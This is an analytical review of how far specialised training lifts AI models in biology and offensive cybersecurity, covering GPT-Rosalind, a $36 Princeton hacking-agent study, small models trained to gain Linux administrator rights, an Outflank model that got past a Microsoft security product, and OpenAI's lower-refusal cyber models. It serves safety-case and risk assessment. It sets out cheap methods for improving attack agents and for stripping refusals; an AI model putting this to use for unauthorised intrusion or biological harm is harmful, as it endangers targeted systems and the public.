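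Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what the sequences do. OpenAI reported only a comparison with people, so the result doesn't show how much the specialised training added.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, then ran both models on the same tests. The first four rows below show results from tests of useful research skill, and the other six from tests OpenAI uses to assess biological risk.

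| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% | +2.4 |
| Genomics analysis | 20.4% | 21.6% | +1.2 |
| LifeSciBench (varied research tasks) | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 |
| Labwork Bench (laboratory protocols) | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 53.3% | +9.2 |
| Knowledge relevant to biological risk | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
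| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |
| Picking out proteins that bind a target | 0.4% | 3.1% | +2.7 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.8% | 13.6% | −0.2 |

OpenAI's figures show that the specialised model scored lower on three risk tests, although OpenAI's text describes virology troubleshooting as the only one. Two of the three differences are under a point and could easily be noise.

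The average gain on the six risk tests is just under two points, about what OpenAI got from training gpt-oss on biology. The gain on TroubleshootingBench is much larger than that average, though the same kind of training had added only about one point to gpt-oss's score on that test. The other large gain is on Labwork Bench, which also covers practical laboratory work. OpenAI built both tests from material that is not public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

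The TroubleshootingBench result is somewhat uncertain because the test has 156 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about four points if the model answers each question once. Some of the gain could also come from fewer refusals, since OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't say whether it removed GPT-5.5's refusals before the comparison. Questions about ordinary protocols probably prompt few refusals, though. Together, the TroubleshootingBench and Labwork Bench results suggest that good data can improve a strong model's practical skill by more than the gpt-oss study implied.

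Some of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain over GPT-5.5 was available without specialised training. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer each question. It scored 49.6% on TroubleshootingBench, closing about 60% of the gap between the other two models, and 81.7% on risk-related knowledge, slightly more than GPT-Rosalind-5.5. A developer who compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only with the standard GPT-5.5 would therefore have overestimated the effect of the training.

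The size of the gain also depends on the scoring method. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* gives the share of tasks that each model passed exactly, which was 25.7% for GPT-5.5 and 36.1% for GPT-Rosalind. That gap is 10.4 points, compared with fewer than five in the system card. The card's figures may include credit for partly correct answers. If so, a model that gets slightly more of each task right can complete many more tasks without a mistake, and a safety case that reports only average scores would not show this.

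These comparisons cover only OpenAI's own general models. According to R&D World, OpenAI's benchmark left out Anthropic's Claude models, so GPT-Rosalind's lead over the best general model at the time may have been smaller.

OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology but below Critical, the same level as GPT-5.5, so the extra training did not move the model across a threshold. OpenAI safeguards the specialised version differently, relying mainly on vetting the organisations that use it and not automatically blocking unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

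### From harmless training to hazardous tasks

OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on creating biological threats, yet the model improved on TroubleshootingBench and on risk-related knowledge. This makes sense because someone who can work out why an ordinary experiment failed can often do the same for a dangerous one. The lower virology score suggests that the benefit varies by subject.

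Similarly, researchers reported in January 2026 that open models fine-tuned on a frontier model's harmless chemistry answers also improved on hazardous chemistry tasks. Providers' screens for harmful content would not catch this kind of training.

### Protein design without a specialised model

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI showed that general models can design protein structures, which usually requires a specialised model. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the models do this by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

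In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. More than half of the successes were for a single target and only one was for the hardest, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

Specialised models turned GPT-6.2's protein shapes into amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The same report says the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, gave a success rate of 19%. The two experiments were separate, so the gap between their success rates is only a rough guide, but GPT-6.2 does not seem to have overtaken specialised models at this task.

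GPT-6.2 did better when changing part of an existing protein. It redesigned the binding loops of several antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their target. In computer tests, an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements for 43.7% of designs built around a fixed structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage adds that the models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and that memorised answers may have raised some of the scores.

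Choosing which designs will work may be the harder part. In OpenAI's June tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had to pick the one protein that bound its target from a set of five, all rated highly by a specialised program. It succeeded within four tries only 3.1% of the time. Binding is also only an early step, because a useful protein must be stable and specific and have the right effect in a living cell.

None of this required a customer to fine-tune a model. Someone who wants help with protein design can use a recent general model with existing specialised programs. As with documents, a test of fine-tuning should therefore give the original model the same programs.

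The result also doesn't show that specialised training is useless. OpenAI sells GPT-6 as a general model for every kind of work, but its training may well have included many biology problems. Developers can add specialist practice to a general model's training. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) notes that ether0's chemistry tasks are now available in NeMo Gym, Nvidia's toolkit for training language agents. Anthropic also treats chemistry as a skill for its general model, and its *Making Claude a chemist* describes how a model has to handle several ways of representing the same molecule.

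### How long a tuned model stays ahead

General models often catch up quickly with adapted ones. Jeong and colleagues point out that on a medical leaderboard, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a general model released in April 2024, outscored a medical model with 70 billion weights from the previous year. Anyone who had paid to adapt the older model could soon have got better results from a free model about a ninth of the size.

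The pattern in OpenAI's models is less clear because few published tests compare a specialised model with the next general one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026, just over three weeks after the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four knowledge benchmarks, the model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested, though those may not have included GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rates the new model High in biology, the same as both its predecessors.

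TroubleshootingBench scores can be used to estimate the head start that specialised training gives. o3 scored about 32%, and GPT-5.5, released about a year later, scored 44%. At that rate, a nine-point gain equals about nine months of general progress. This estimate is rough because it rests on two models, which OpenAI may have tested under different conditions. On ProtocolQA, the specialised training gave no head start, and GPT-5.5 scored no better than o3.

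Progress can be faster on other tasks. oaoage reports that GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6 a few months earlier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also reports that GPT-6 Astra interprets raw data from routine laboratory work better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Any claim of uplift therefore needs a date. If a tuned model scores 53% when the best general model scores 44%, it has a nine-point advantage. That advantage disappears for anyone who can use either model once a general model reaches 53%, so the customer may have gained only a lead of several months.

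For a safety case, though, the existence of a better general model often doesn't matter. An attacker may be unable to use that model's full skill because it refuses dangerous requests or because its developer vets users. A weaker open model, fine-tuned in private, could still be the most capable one available to that person. The baseline should therefore be the best model the attacker could use, given the same tools and documents as the tuned model. If a developer has argued that its own model is too weak to cause harm, a tuned version that crosses the threshold disproves the argument, even if newer models crossed it months ago.

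A customer can also repeat the training on each new model. OpenAI does this itself. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) at the end of October. Outsiders can do the same with open models, and the second attempt should take less work because most of the tasks and graders already exist. FutureHouse has published ether0's weights, graders and test problems. A developer estimating what customers could add to its newest model should assume that some of them already have a dataset and grader from training the previous one.

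## A Princeton test of a hacking agent on a $36 budget

The teams that adapted models for science had good data and often large budgets. Someone with neither may still be able to improve a hacking agent, because the agent can practise on challenges where success is clear. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours of computing on an H100 chip, which they priced at under $36. Most of the team worked at Princeton.

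In the Princeton study, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40%. This was the study's largest gain, and it came from changing the agent's instructions between attempts, which doesn't change the model's weights. The study also tested fine-tuning, but that helped less.

### The agent and the challenges

The agent consisted of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from 2024, and a control program that let it run commands and submit answers. Wei and colleagues imagined an attacker who could learn only from whether each attempt succeeded. They ruled out help from people, stronger models or any other outside source, so that any gain would come from the agent itself.

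The main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. The team dropped ten that the agent had no way to solve, for example because a server no longer existed. They split the other 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test challenges on a single try. A 40% relative gain raises that to about 81%, or roughly 29 of the 36 challenges instead of 21. The budget covered the whole test, so the attacker spent about a dollar per challenge.

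### Five things the attacker could change

An attacker can use computing time before an attack, which can improve the agent against many targets, or during the attack, which usually helps only against the current target. Wei and colleagues tested five changes, which they call degrees of freedom.

| Change | How it works | When it uses computing time | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | The same agent starts again from the beginning | During the attack | Eight hours buy 33 tries |
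| Longer attempts | The agent can take more steps before it has to stop | During the attack | Gains on a single try end at 40 steps, after 2.5 hours |
| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model writes advice for its next try | During the attack | Eight hours buy 15 tries |
| Self-training | The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful practice attempts | Before the attack | 7.1 hours, including one run through the test |
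| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites the part of the control program that decides how it plans and uses tools | Before the attack | About two hours per rewrite |

In the safety tests that Wei and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI already gave o3 and o4-mini 12 tries at each challenge, and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. None of the earlier tests in their comparison covered the last three changes in the table.

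### Where the 40% came from

Prompt refinement produced the highest score within the budget. After each failed attempt, the model read a record of what it had done, then wrote down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next attempt began with that advice.

The headline figure compares an unmodified agent that had one try with a refined agent that had many. To see what the advice added, the better comparison is with an unmodified agent that also had many tries. The study's appendix gives the average number of test challenges, out of 36, that remained unsolved:

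| Tries | Plain retries | Prompt refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

After ten tries, the unmodified agent had solved about 81% of the challenges, so retries alone produced almost all of the headline gain. Prompt refinement was ahead from the second try onwards, but always by less than one challenge. That lead could easily be noise, because the first rows of the two columns differ by more than one challenge even though both show the same unmodified agent. Wei and colleagues rank prompt refinement as the riskiest of the five changes, but its results here are barely distinguishable from those of plain retries.

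The paper's worked example also leaves it unclear how much the agent's advice to itself helped. The agent had to decode a short message written in a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed amount, and it advised itself to build a list of likely keys. But it had already decoded most of the message, and it finally succeeded by correcting the capital letters.

*The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei's blog post about the study, warns that fine-tuning services and repeated queries both help attackers, and soon afterwards gives the $36 figure. A reader could easily connect the figure to the fine-tuning services. That would be a serious mistake for a developer, because closing a fine-tuning service would leave most of this gain available to anyone who can run the model repeatedly. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers keep increasing the number and length of attempts until scores stop rising.

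### Fine-tuning on 33 successes

For the self-training test, the team ran the agent once on each of the 54 practice challenges and kept the 33 successful attempts. They split these into 181 prompt-response pairs for supervised fine-tuning. They trained one version of the model on five passes through the data and another on ten.

According to the study's charts, the version with five passes did better than the original on the unseen test challenges, whether it had one try or several. The improvement looks like elicitation, since every training example was something the model had already done without help. Notably, though, training on so few examples seemed to help with new challenges.

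The version trained for longer, with ten passes, did better on a first try at the practice challenges, but its attempts became less varied, and it did worse when it had many tries. Yue and colleagues saw a similar loss of range after reinforcement learning in mathematics. The ten-pass version also failed twice as many test challenges by repeating the same response until it ran out of steps, 1.8 per run instead of 0.9.

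Figures in the appendix cast doubt on even the modest gain from five passes. The original model failed an average of 16.2 test challenges per run, compared with 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. By that count, fine-tuning didn't help when the model had one try at each challenge. Wei and colleagues do not explain why these figures don't match their charts. The differences are smaller than one challenge, so the effect of fine-tuning here was probably small and may have been zero.

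Workflow refinement did better on the same measure, cutting failures from 16.2 to 13.2 after two rewrites. Almost all of that improvement came from the agent writing commands in a format its control program could read. It probably hadn't learned anything about security. A developer who found a three-challenge gain after fine-tuning would need to check whether it had the same cause.

The cost given for self-training is also a little low, because the 7.1 hours cover only collecting the successful attempts, training once and running the test. An attacker who didn't know in advance that five passes would work better than ten would have to pay for several training runs.

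Learning from successes has another problem. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that researchers often accept an attempt as training data because it produced the right flag, without checking how the agent found it. A lucky guess or a shortcut then counts as a good example, and with only 33 examples, a few of these could matter.

Harder challenges would also have yielded few successful solutions for self-training. Wei and colleagues tested retries and longer attempts on two harder sets. Per run, the agent solved an average of 6.5 of the 200 challenges from university competitions and 2.6 of the 40 from professional ones. An attacker who can't collect enough successful solutions from the model needs to get them elsewhere.

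In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 486 successful attempts by two stronger models. This raised its single-try score on InterCode CTF from 65.9% to 83.5%. The gain was much clearer than from self-training, but it depended on outside help that the Princeton study ruled out.

### Targets that can and can't be reset

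The value of fine-tuning depends partly on what happens when an attack fails. With some targets, which Wei and colleagues call "non-stateful", the attacker can restore the original state or try again on an identical copy. Examples include a program on the attacker's own computer and a stolen file of scrambled passwords, where the attacker can keep guessing in private.

Other targets change in response to what the attacker does. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a company's network may block an address after suspicious activity. Wei and colleagues call these targets "stateful" and assume that the attacker gets one try. That rules out plain retries and prompt refinement, the two changes that raised the score most.

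Suppose fine-tuning raises an agent's chance of success from 20% to 40% per try. If the target can't be reset, the attacker gets only one try, so fine-tuning doubles the chance of success. If the target can be reset, the original agent would already have about a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries, so fine-tuning could add no more than 3.5 percentage points. The same training can therefore help a lot in attacking a live network but hardly at all in searching downloaded software for flaws.

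Single-try scores are therefore the relevant ones for targets that can't be reset, and the Princeton evidence for fine-tuning is weakest on those scores. Customers also have alternatives to fine-tuning. *SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini fixed and had the models improve their own written instructions. They practised on fewer than 200 tasks from CyberGym, a test in which an agent has to trigger known flaws in real software.

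On 80 new tasks, with one try at each, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 49% to 67.5% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 38% to 55%. When GPT-5.4-mini used the instructions GPT-5.4 had written, it reached 65%. An attacker could prepare this way with a closed model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune. Doing so would cost more than $36, since a single attempt can cost several dollars. The models also learned from bug reports and patches for the practice tasks, which the Princeton rules would not have allowed.

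Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could study a target from outside and build a copy to practise on. Like any preparation, this works only if the practice resembles the real target. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), Ondřej, Shin and colleagues trained attack agents on five versions of a simulated company network and tested them on a sixth that differed only in its network addresses. Some of the trained agents did significantly worse on the new version. The most successful agents were language models working from prompts, without training on the network. The study doesn't show how well a fine-tuned language model would perform on a changed network, but it is a reason not to assume that practice on a copy will carry over to the original.

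### Stronger models and harder tests

The Princeton results cover an old model on easy challenges. Zhuo and colleagues ran nearly the same set of challenges with a different control program, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 86.8% on a single try. A general model from early 2025 could therefore beat the improved Princeton agent with no preparation. Qwen2.5-Coder itself scored 68.1% in their tests, ten points above the Princeton baseline. The comparison is rough because the challenges differed slightly, but the Princeton control program may have held back the baseline agent.

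Models have improved a lot since then. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in one of its hacking test suites, which would take a person up to 12 hours. Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on this kind of task as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

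No one seems to have published a repeat of the self-training experiment on a model this strong. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026) reports average gains of about 24% on CyberGym from fine-tuning open models, but that work used 164,269 recorded attempts and drew on stronger models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, also with far more resources than the Princeton attacker had, and the model improved little.

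Other work in 2026 has extended the parts of the study that did not change the model's weights. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four newer open models on competition challenges, simulated break-ins and real software flaws. After each failure, the model diagnosed what had gone wrong and rewrote parts of its own agent, including the strategy, the tools and the way the agent read the results of its commands. The system kept several versions of the agent at a time and continued with the most promising.

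Giving these models 16 plain tries instead of four raised their average success rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Rewriting the agent between attempts, with at most 16 attempts in total, beat 16 plain tries by an average of 13.6 points. This is much stronger evidence for refinement than the Princeton counts, though Fan and colleagues changed far more than the prompt. It also means a developer can't treat a flat pass@k curve as the limit of what a model can do without fine-tuning.

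Longer attempts have become more useful too. In the Princeton study, the agent stopped benefiting from extra steps after 40, often because it had got stuck in a loop. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular, a security company, in which models released since November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget for an attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise reports that performance on two simulated networks that require long chains of steps rose with computing time and showed no sign of levelling off.

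Unlike retries, a longer attempt can help against a target that can't be reset, provided the extra steps don't set off an alarm. The length of attempts also complicates any test of fine-tuning. If a developer stops every attempt at 10 million tokens, a fine-tuned model that only needs fewer tokens may solve tasks that the original would have solved with a higher limit. The developer could then conclude that fine-tuning had added a hacking skill when it had only saved a few dollars.

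## Small models trained for security work

The Princeton team's self-trained agent had only 33 successful attempts to learn from. Security companies and research groups can often get solutions from a stronger model or build thousands of practice tasks. Several have used these to train small open models for security work, and some report large gains. Anyone writing a safety case needs to know whether these models outperformed the best general models or only matched them at lower cost, and whether they also improved at tasks they weren't trained on.

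### Gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, ran the most carefully controlled of these projects. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, they trained Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, to gain administrator rights on a Linux machine. The agent starts with an ordinary user account and has to find and exploit a mistake in the machine's setup. Intruders do this after getting into a system, and security testers do it to find the mistakes first. The team wanted a model that testers could run on their own computers, because testers often can't send details of a client's machines to an outside company.

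Each machine holds a random secret that only an administrator can read. The agent succeeds if it gets the secret, so a program can check the result.

The team wrote software that generates practice machines with ten types of mistake. Names, passwords and file locations vary between machines. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger open-weight model, solved many of these machines, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 2,000 of DeepSeek's successful attempts. They then used reinforcement learning on more generated machines, with a reward for gaining administrator rights and a small bonus for doing so quickly. Both stages used LoRA.

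The final test was a published set of 12 machines, which two professional testers had judged representative. To stop the model from memorising answers, the team removed the test's passwords, file locations and other telltale details from the software that generated the practice machines. They also scanned every training example for those details and found none. They chose training settings on a separate set of generated machines and used the 12 test machines only for the final evaluation.

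These precautions rule out memorised details, but the model had still practised on the types of mistake found in 10 of the 12 test machines. Of the other two, one has no close counterpart in training and one contains a type that the team deliberately left out.

### Results and cost

Each model made ten attempts at each test machine, or 120 in total. The main score is the share of attempts that succeeded within 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model and any commands it runs.

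| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Running cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 40.8% | 0.41 cents |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.2% | 0.27 cents |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 93.3% | 0.21 cents |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | 2.9 cents |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | about 1.2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% | 0.47 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 17.6 cents |

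The trained model more than doubled its success rate and beat an untrained model almost eight times its size. It succeeded within five rounds 78.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Finishing in fewer rounds may not make it harder to detect, because the model can run several commands in one round.

But with 20 rounds, the trained model did not outperform the best general models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, succeeded in all but one of its 120 attempts. An attacker who could rent a server large enough to run it would have got better results without training anything. The small model's advantage is that it takes up about 8 gigabytes instead of 160, so it fits on a single consumer graphics card.

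Normann and colleagues put the cost of training at about $121, for about 13 hours on four H100 chips. They estimate that the model would recover that cost after about 700 successes if it replaced Claude Opus 4.7. If it replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash, it would need about 47,000, because it would save only about a quarter of a cent per success.

The $121 does not include collecting the examples, the final evaluation or the training runs the team did not use. The team trained four versions with different rewards for 1,000 steps each, then kept one as it stood at step 300. If every step cost the same, those four runs alone would have cost about $1,400. Someone repeating the work could skip most of this, since the team published its code, data and finished model.

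A developer testing its own model would also have to search for good settings. The team prepared the supervised examples in six ways, and the resulting models solved between 51% and 73% of new generated machines. A developer that tried only the worst of the six would have underestimated the effect of this stage by about 22 percentage points.

### How far the skill carried over

The trained model failed eight times, all on the machine with the type of mistake left out of its training. It solved that machine in two of ten attempts, or three when allowed up to 60 rounds. In each failed attempt, it found the opening but could not complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B solved the machine in all ten attempts without any special training, probably because it had learned more about the relevant software in pre-training.

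The 93.3% average therefore depends on the test containing mostly familiar mistakes. If half the machines had been as unfamiliar as the left-out one, the trained model would have scored about 60%. This estimate is rough because only one type was left out, but it suggests that the model learned ten kinds of job and little general hacking skill.

Longer training made the problem worse. Success on practice machines stayed high while success on new ones fell, in one version from 90% to 75%. The team thinks this version learned to try familiar tricks before looking for evidence that they would work. A customer who measured progress only on the practice machines would not notice the decline.

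It is harder to say how much of the gain was new skill. Normann and colleagues report the success rate of single attempts, so their scores don't show how many machines the original model would have solved with many tries. In a later set of tests, giving the original model 60 rounds per attempt instead of 20 raised its success rate only from 42.1% to 47.5%. Most of the improvement came from training the model to imitate a stronger one, which can teach a model approaches it would rarely or never find by itself.

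In the later tests, the measured gain from training also depended on the prompt. Training added about 48 points with the detailed prompt and almost 67 with a minimal one, where the original model fell to 21.7% and the trained model still scored 88.3%. Some of what training added was the ability to begin without instructions, and an attacker could get the same benefit by writing a better prompt.

### Other tuned security models

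In 2025, Amazon researchers published two ways of training agents on capture-the-flag challenges. Zhuo and colleagues built working copies of 658 public challenges, so that a program could check each solution, and trained a model on 486 successful attempts by stronger models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) instead uses language models to simulate attempts, including the target's responses, and trains an agent on the transcripts, so it needs no working challenges.

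Setting up hundreds of practice systems takes specialist work, and *Cyber-Zero* acknowledges that removing the need for them could make it easier to train agents for attack as well as defence. A customer could also train a model on such transcripts through an ordinary supervised fine-tuning service, because the service wouldn't need to connect to a practice system.

Both projects tested their agents on three collections of challenges, which were new to the agents but the same kind of exercise as their training. The gains seem to have been smaller on harder challenges. Zhuo and colleagues' model gained almost 18 points on InterCode, the high-school set, but its reported overall gain across InterCode and two harder collections was at most 9.9 points.

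In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained models for threat intelligence, the work of collecting and classifying information about attacks. For example, an analyst might read a description of a software flaw and assign it a standard code for the type of weakness and a severity score. They used 32,000 examples from 16 such tasks and tested four open models on 12 benchmarks.

Their method helps with tasks that the model never solves, where reinforcement fine-tuning usually stalls. When none of the model's eight attempts is fully correct, the software gives it the right answer and prompts it to explain briefly why that answer is right. The software filters out poor explanations, then trains the model to produce the good ones without seeing the answer. This raised scores by an average of 4.3 points over standard reinforcement learning.

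A 0% score is therefore even weaker evidence that a customer can't train a model to do a task, at least if the customer already knows the answers. Showing the model answers is less useful for finding unknown flaws, because nobody has those answers yet. The skill also differs from hacking. One of the standards that Alam and colleagues used has 944 codes, so some of the improvement may have come from learning rare codes.

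Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B, released in 2025, by continuing to pre-train Llama 3.1 8B on about 5 billion tokens of cybersecurity text. According to Cisco's technical report, the model matched GPT-4o mini and a Llama model about nine times its size on some security tests. These tests mostly measured knowledge and classification, so they provide little evidence about whether the model could carry out an attack.

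The cheapest project clearly meant for attack came from Outflank, a security company whose red-team testers imitate real attackers. In 2025, Outflank's Kyle Avery presented a model with 7 billion weights that he had trained for about $1,500. Its output got past a leading Microsoft security product about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the general models he tried.

| Project | Starting model | Training | Reported result | Compared with general models of the time |
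|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 2,000 solved machines, then reinforcement learning | +52.5 points | Behind Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 486 solved challenges | +17.6 points on InterCode | Slightly behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| *Cyber-Zero* | A model with 32 billion weights | Simulated transcripts | Up to +11.4 points | About level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
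| Alam and colleagues | Four open models | 32,000 examples | +15.8 points on average | Headline comparison is with other training methods |
| Cisco | Llama 3.1 8B | About 5 billion tokens of text | About +3 to +9 points | Level with GPT-4o mini on some tests |
| Outflank | A model with 7 billion weights | About $1,500 of training | About 8% success | Ahead (less than 1%) |

Outflank's model is the only one of these that clearly outperformed the best general models it was compared with. Some of that lead may exist because general models don't fully comply with this kind of request. The gap is also partly in reliability. A model that succeeds 8% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent tries, while a model that succeeds 1% of the time would need about 100 tries to match that. For someone who can test each result privately, the training saved about 88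 tries.

The other models mostly caught up with frontier models. They were cheaper and more private, and the developer could not take them away. They can still help an attacker whom the frontier companies would refuse, but that attacker could also wait for a better open model.

### Why gpt-oss gained less

Normann and colleagues' 52-point gain looks very different from OpenAI's result with gpt-oss, whose hacking scores barely moved despite a much larger budget.

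One likely reason is that Qwen3 4B had much more room to improve than gpt-oss. It started 58 points behind its teacher, and training closed about 90% of that gap. gpt-oss was already close to o3 and gained little from imitating a precursor of o3, perhaps because much of the two models' knowledge already overlapped.

The range of tasks differed too. The Vienna team's software could produce unlimited practice machines, nearly all with the same types of mistake as the test. OpenAI's challenges came from several branches of security, and its final test was harder than the practice challenges. A model can become very good at ten types of problem without noticeably improving on a test that covers hundreds.

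So a broad test can also miss a large but narrow gain. Suppose a company tests its model on 200 hacking challenges, only ten of which require gaining administrator rights. If a customer's training raised success on those ten from 41% to 93%, the total score would rise by only 2.6 percentage points. The company could easily dismiss that as chance, even though the model had become much more useful for one step of a real attack.

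A customer could also repeat the process for other steps. Normann and colleagues point out that one copy of the original model can serve many sets of LoRA weights, each trained for a different task. The computing for each set would cost only a few hundred dollars. Most of the work would go into building a practice environment for each new step, and some environments would be much harder to build than a badly configured machine.

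### OpenAI's cyber models

The small-model projects provide little evidence about what happens when someone trains a model that is already strong. OpenAI has done this several times, and its documents suggest that the early versions differed from the general models mainly in how often they refused.

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for security professionals whose identity and work it had checked. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the model as trained to refuse less and to have additional security skills, such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without access to its source code.

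The announcement contains no scores, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 lacked this skill or refused to use it. A later document suggests that it refused. In May, OpenAI let approved defenders use the general GPT-5.5 model, with looser safeguards, for tasks that included reverse engineering, so by then, at least, this work didn't require a specialised model.

OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it did not intend the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to be significantly more skilled than GPT-5.5, and that it trained the model mainly to be "more permissive on security-related tasks". It did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to score higher on every security test, and recommended GPT-5.5 for most defensive work.

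The same document shows how the levels of access differ. When a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards refuses, but the version for approved defenders writes one. When the user then asks to run the attack against a live website, the defenders' version refuses and GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that GPT-5.5-Cyber was the better hacker, when the difference could come entirely from which requests each model refuses.

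GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* likewise describes it as highly compliant with requests for authorised vulnerability research, and reports that OpenAI allowed only approved users to access it.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November, calls the new model "a major leap in security research" and says that it is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI also trained it to stay within the limits that a researcher sets, such as which systems it may attack. This training can make a model more useful without making it more dangerous, because a tester can give it more freedom if it reliably leaves other systems alone.

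Some of GPT-6 Cyber's skill comes from the general model it is built on. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) identifies it as a version of GPT-6 Astra, which already met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The general model had improved sharply before any specialised version came out. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, first released about ten weeks earlier.

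To measure what the specialised training added, OpenAI would need to compare GPT-6 Cyber with a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra. Using the public version of Astra would overstate the gain because, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI blocked that version from advanced tasks such as writing exploits.

OpenAI seems to expect any lead from specialised training to be short-lived. When it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, it predicted that future general models would "rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today". It still kept making specialised versions, which makes sense if their main purpose is to give approved users a model that refuses less.

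### When the starting model is already strong

The biggest advantage of the small-model projects was having a stronger model to imitate. Imitating DeepSeek V4 Flash gave Qwen3 4B about 38 of its 52 points. A customer who starts with one of the strongest models available has no better model to copy, and would have to rely on expert solutions, private data or the model's own practice.

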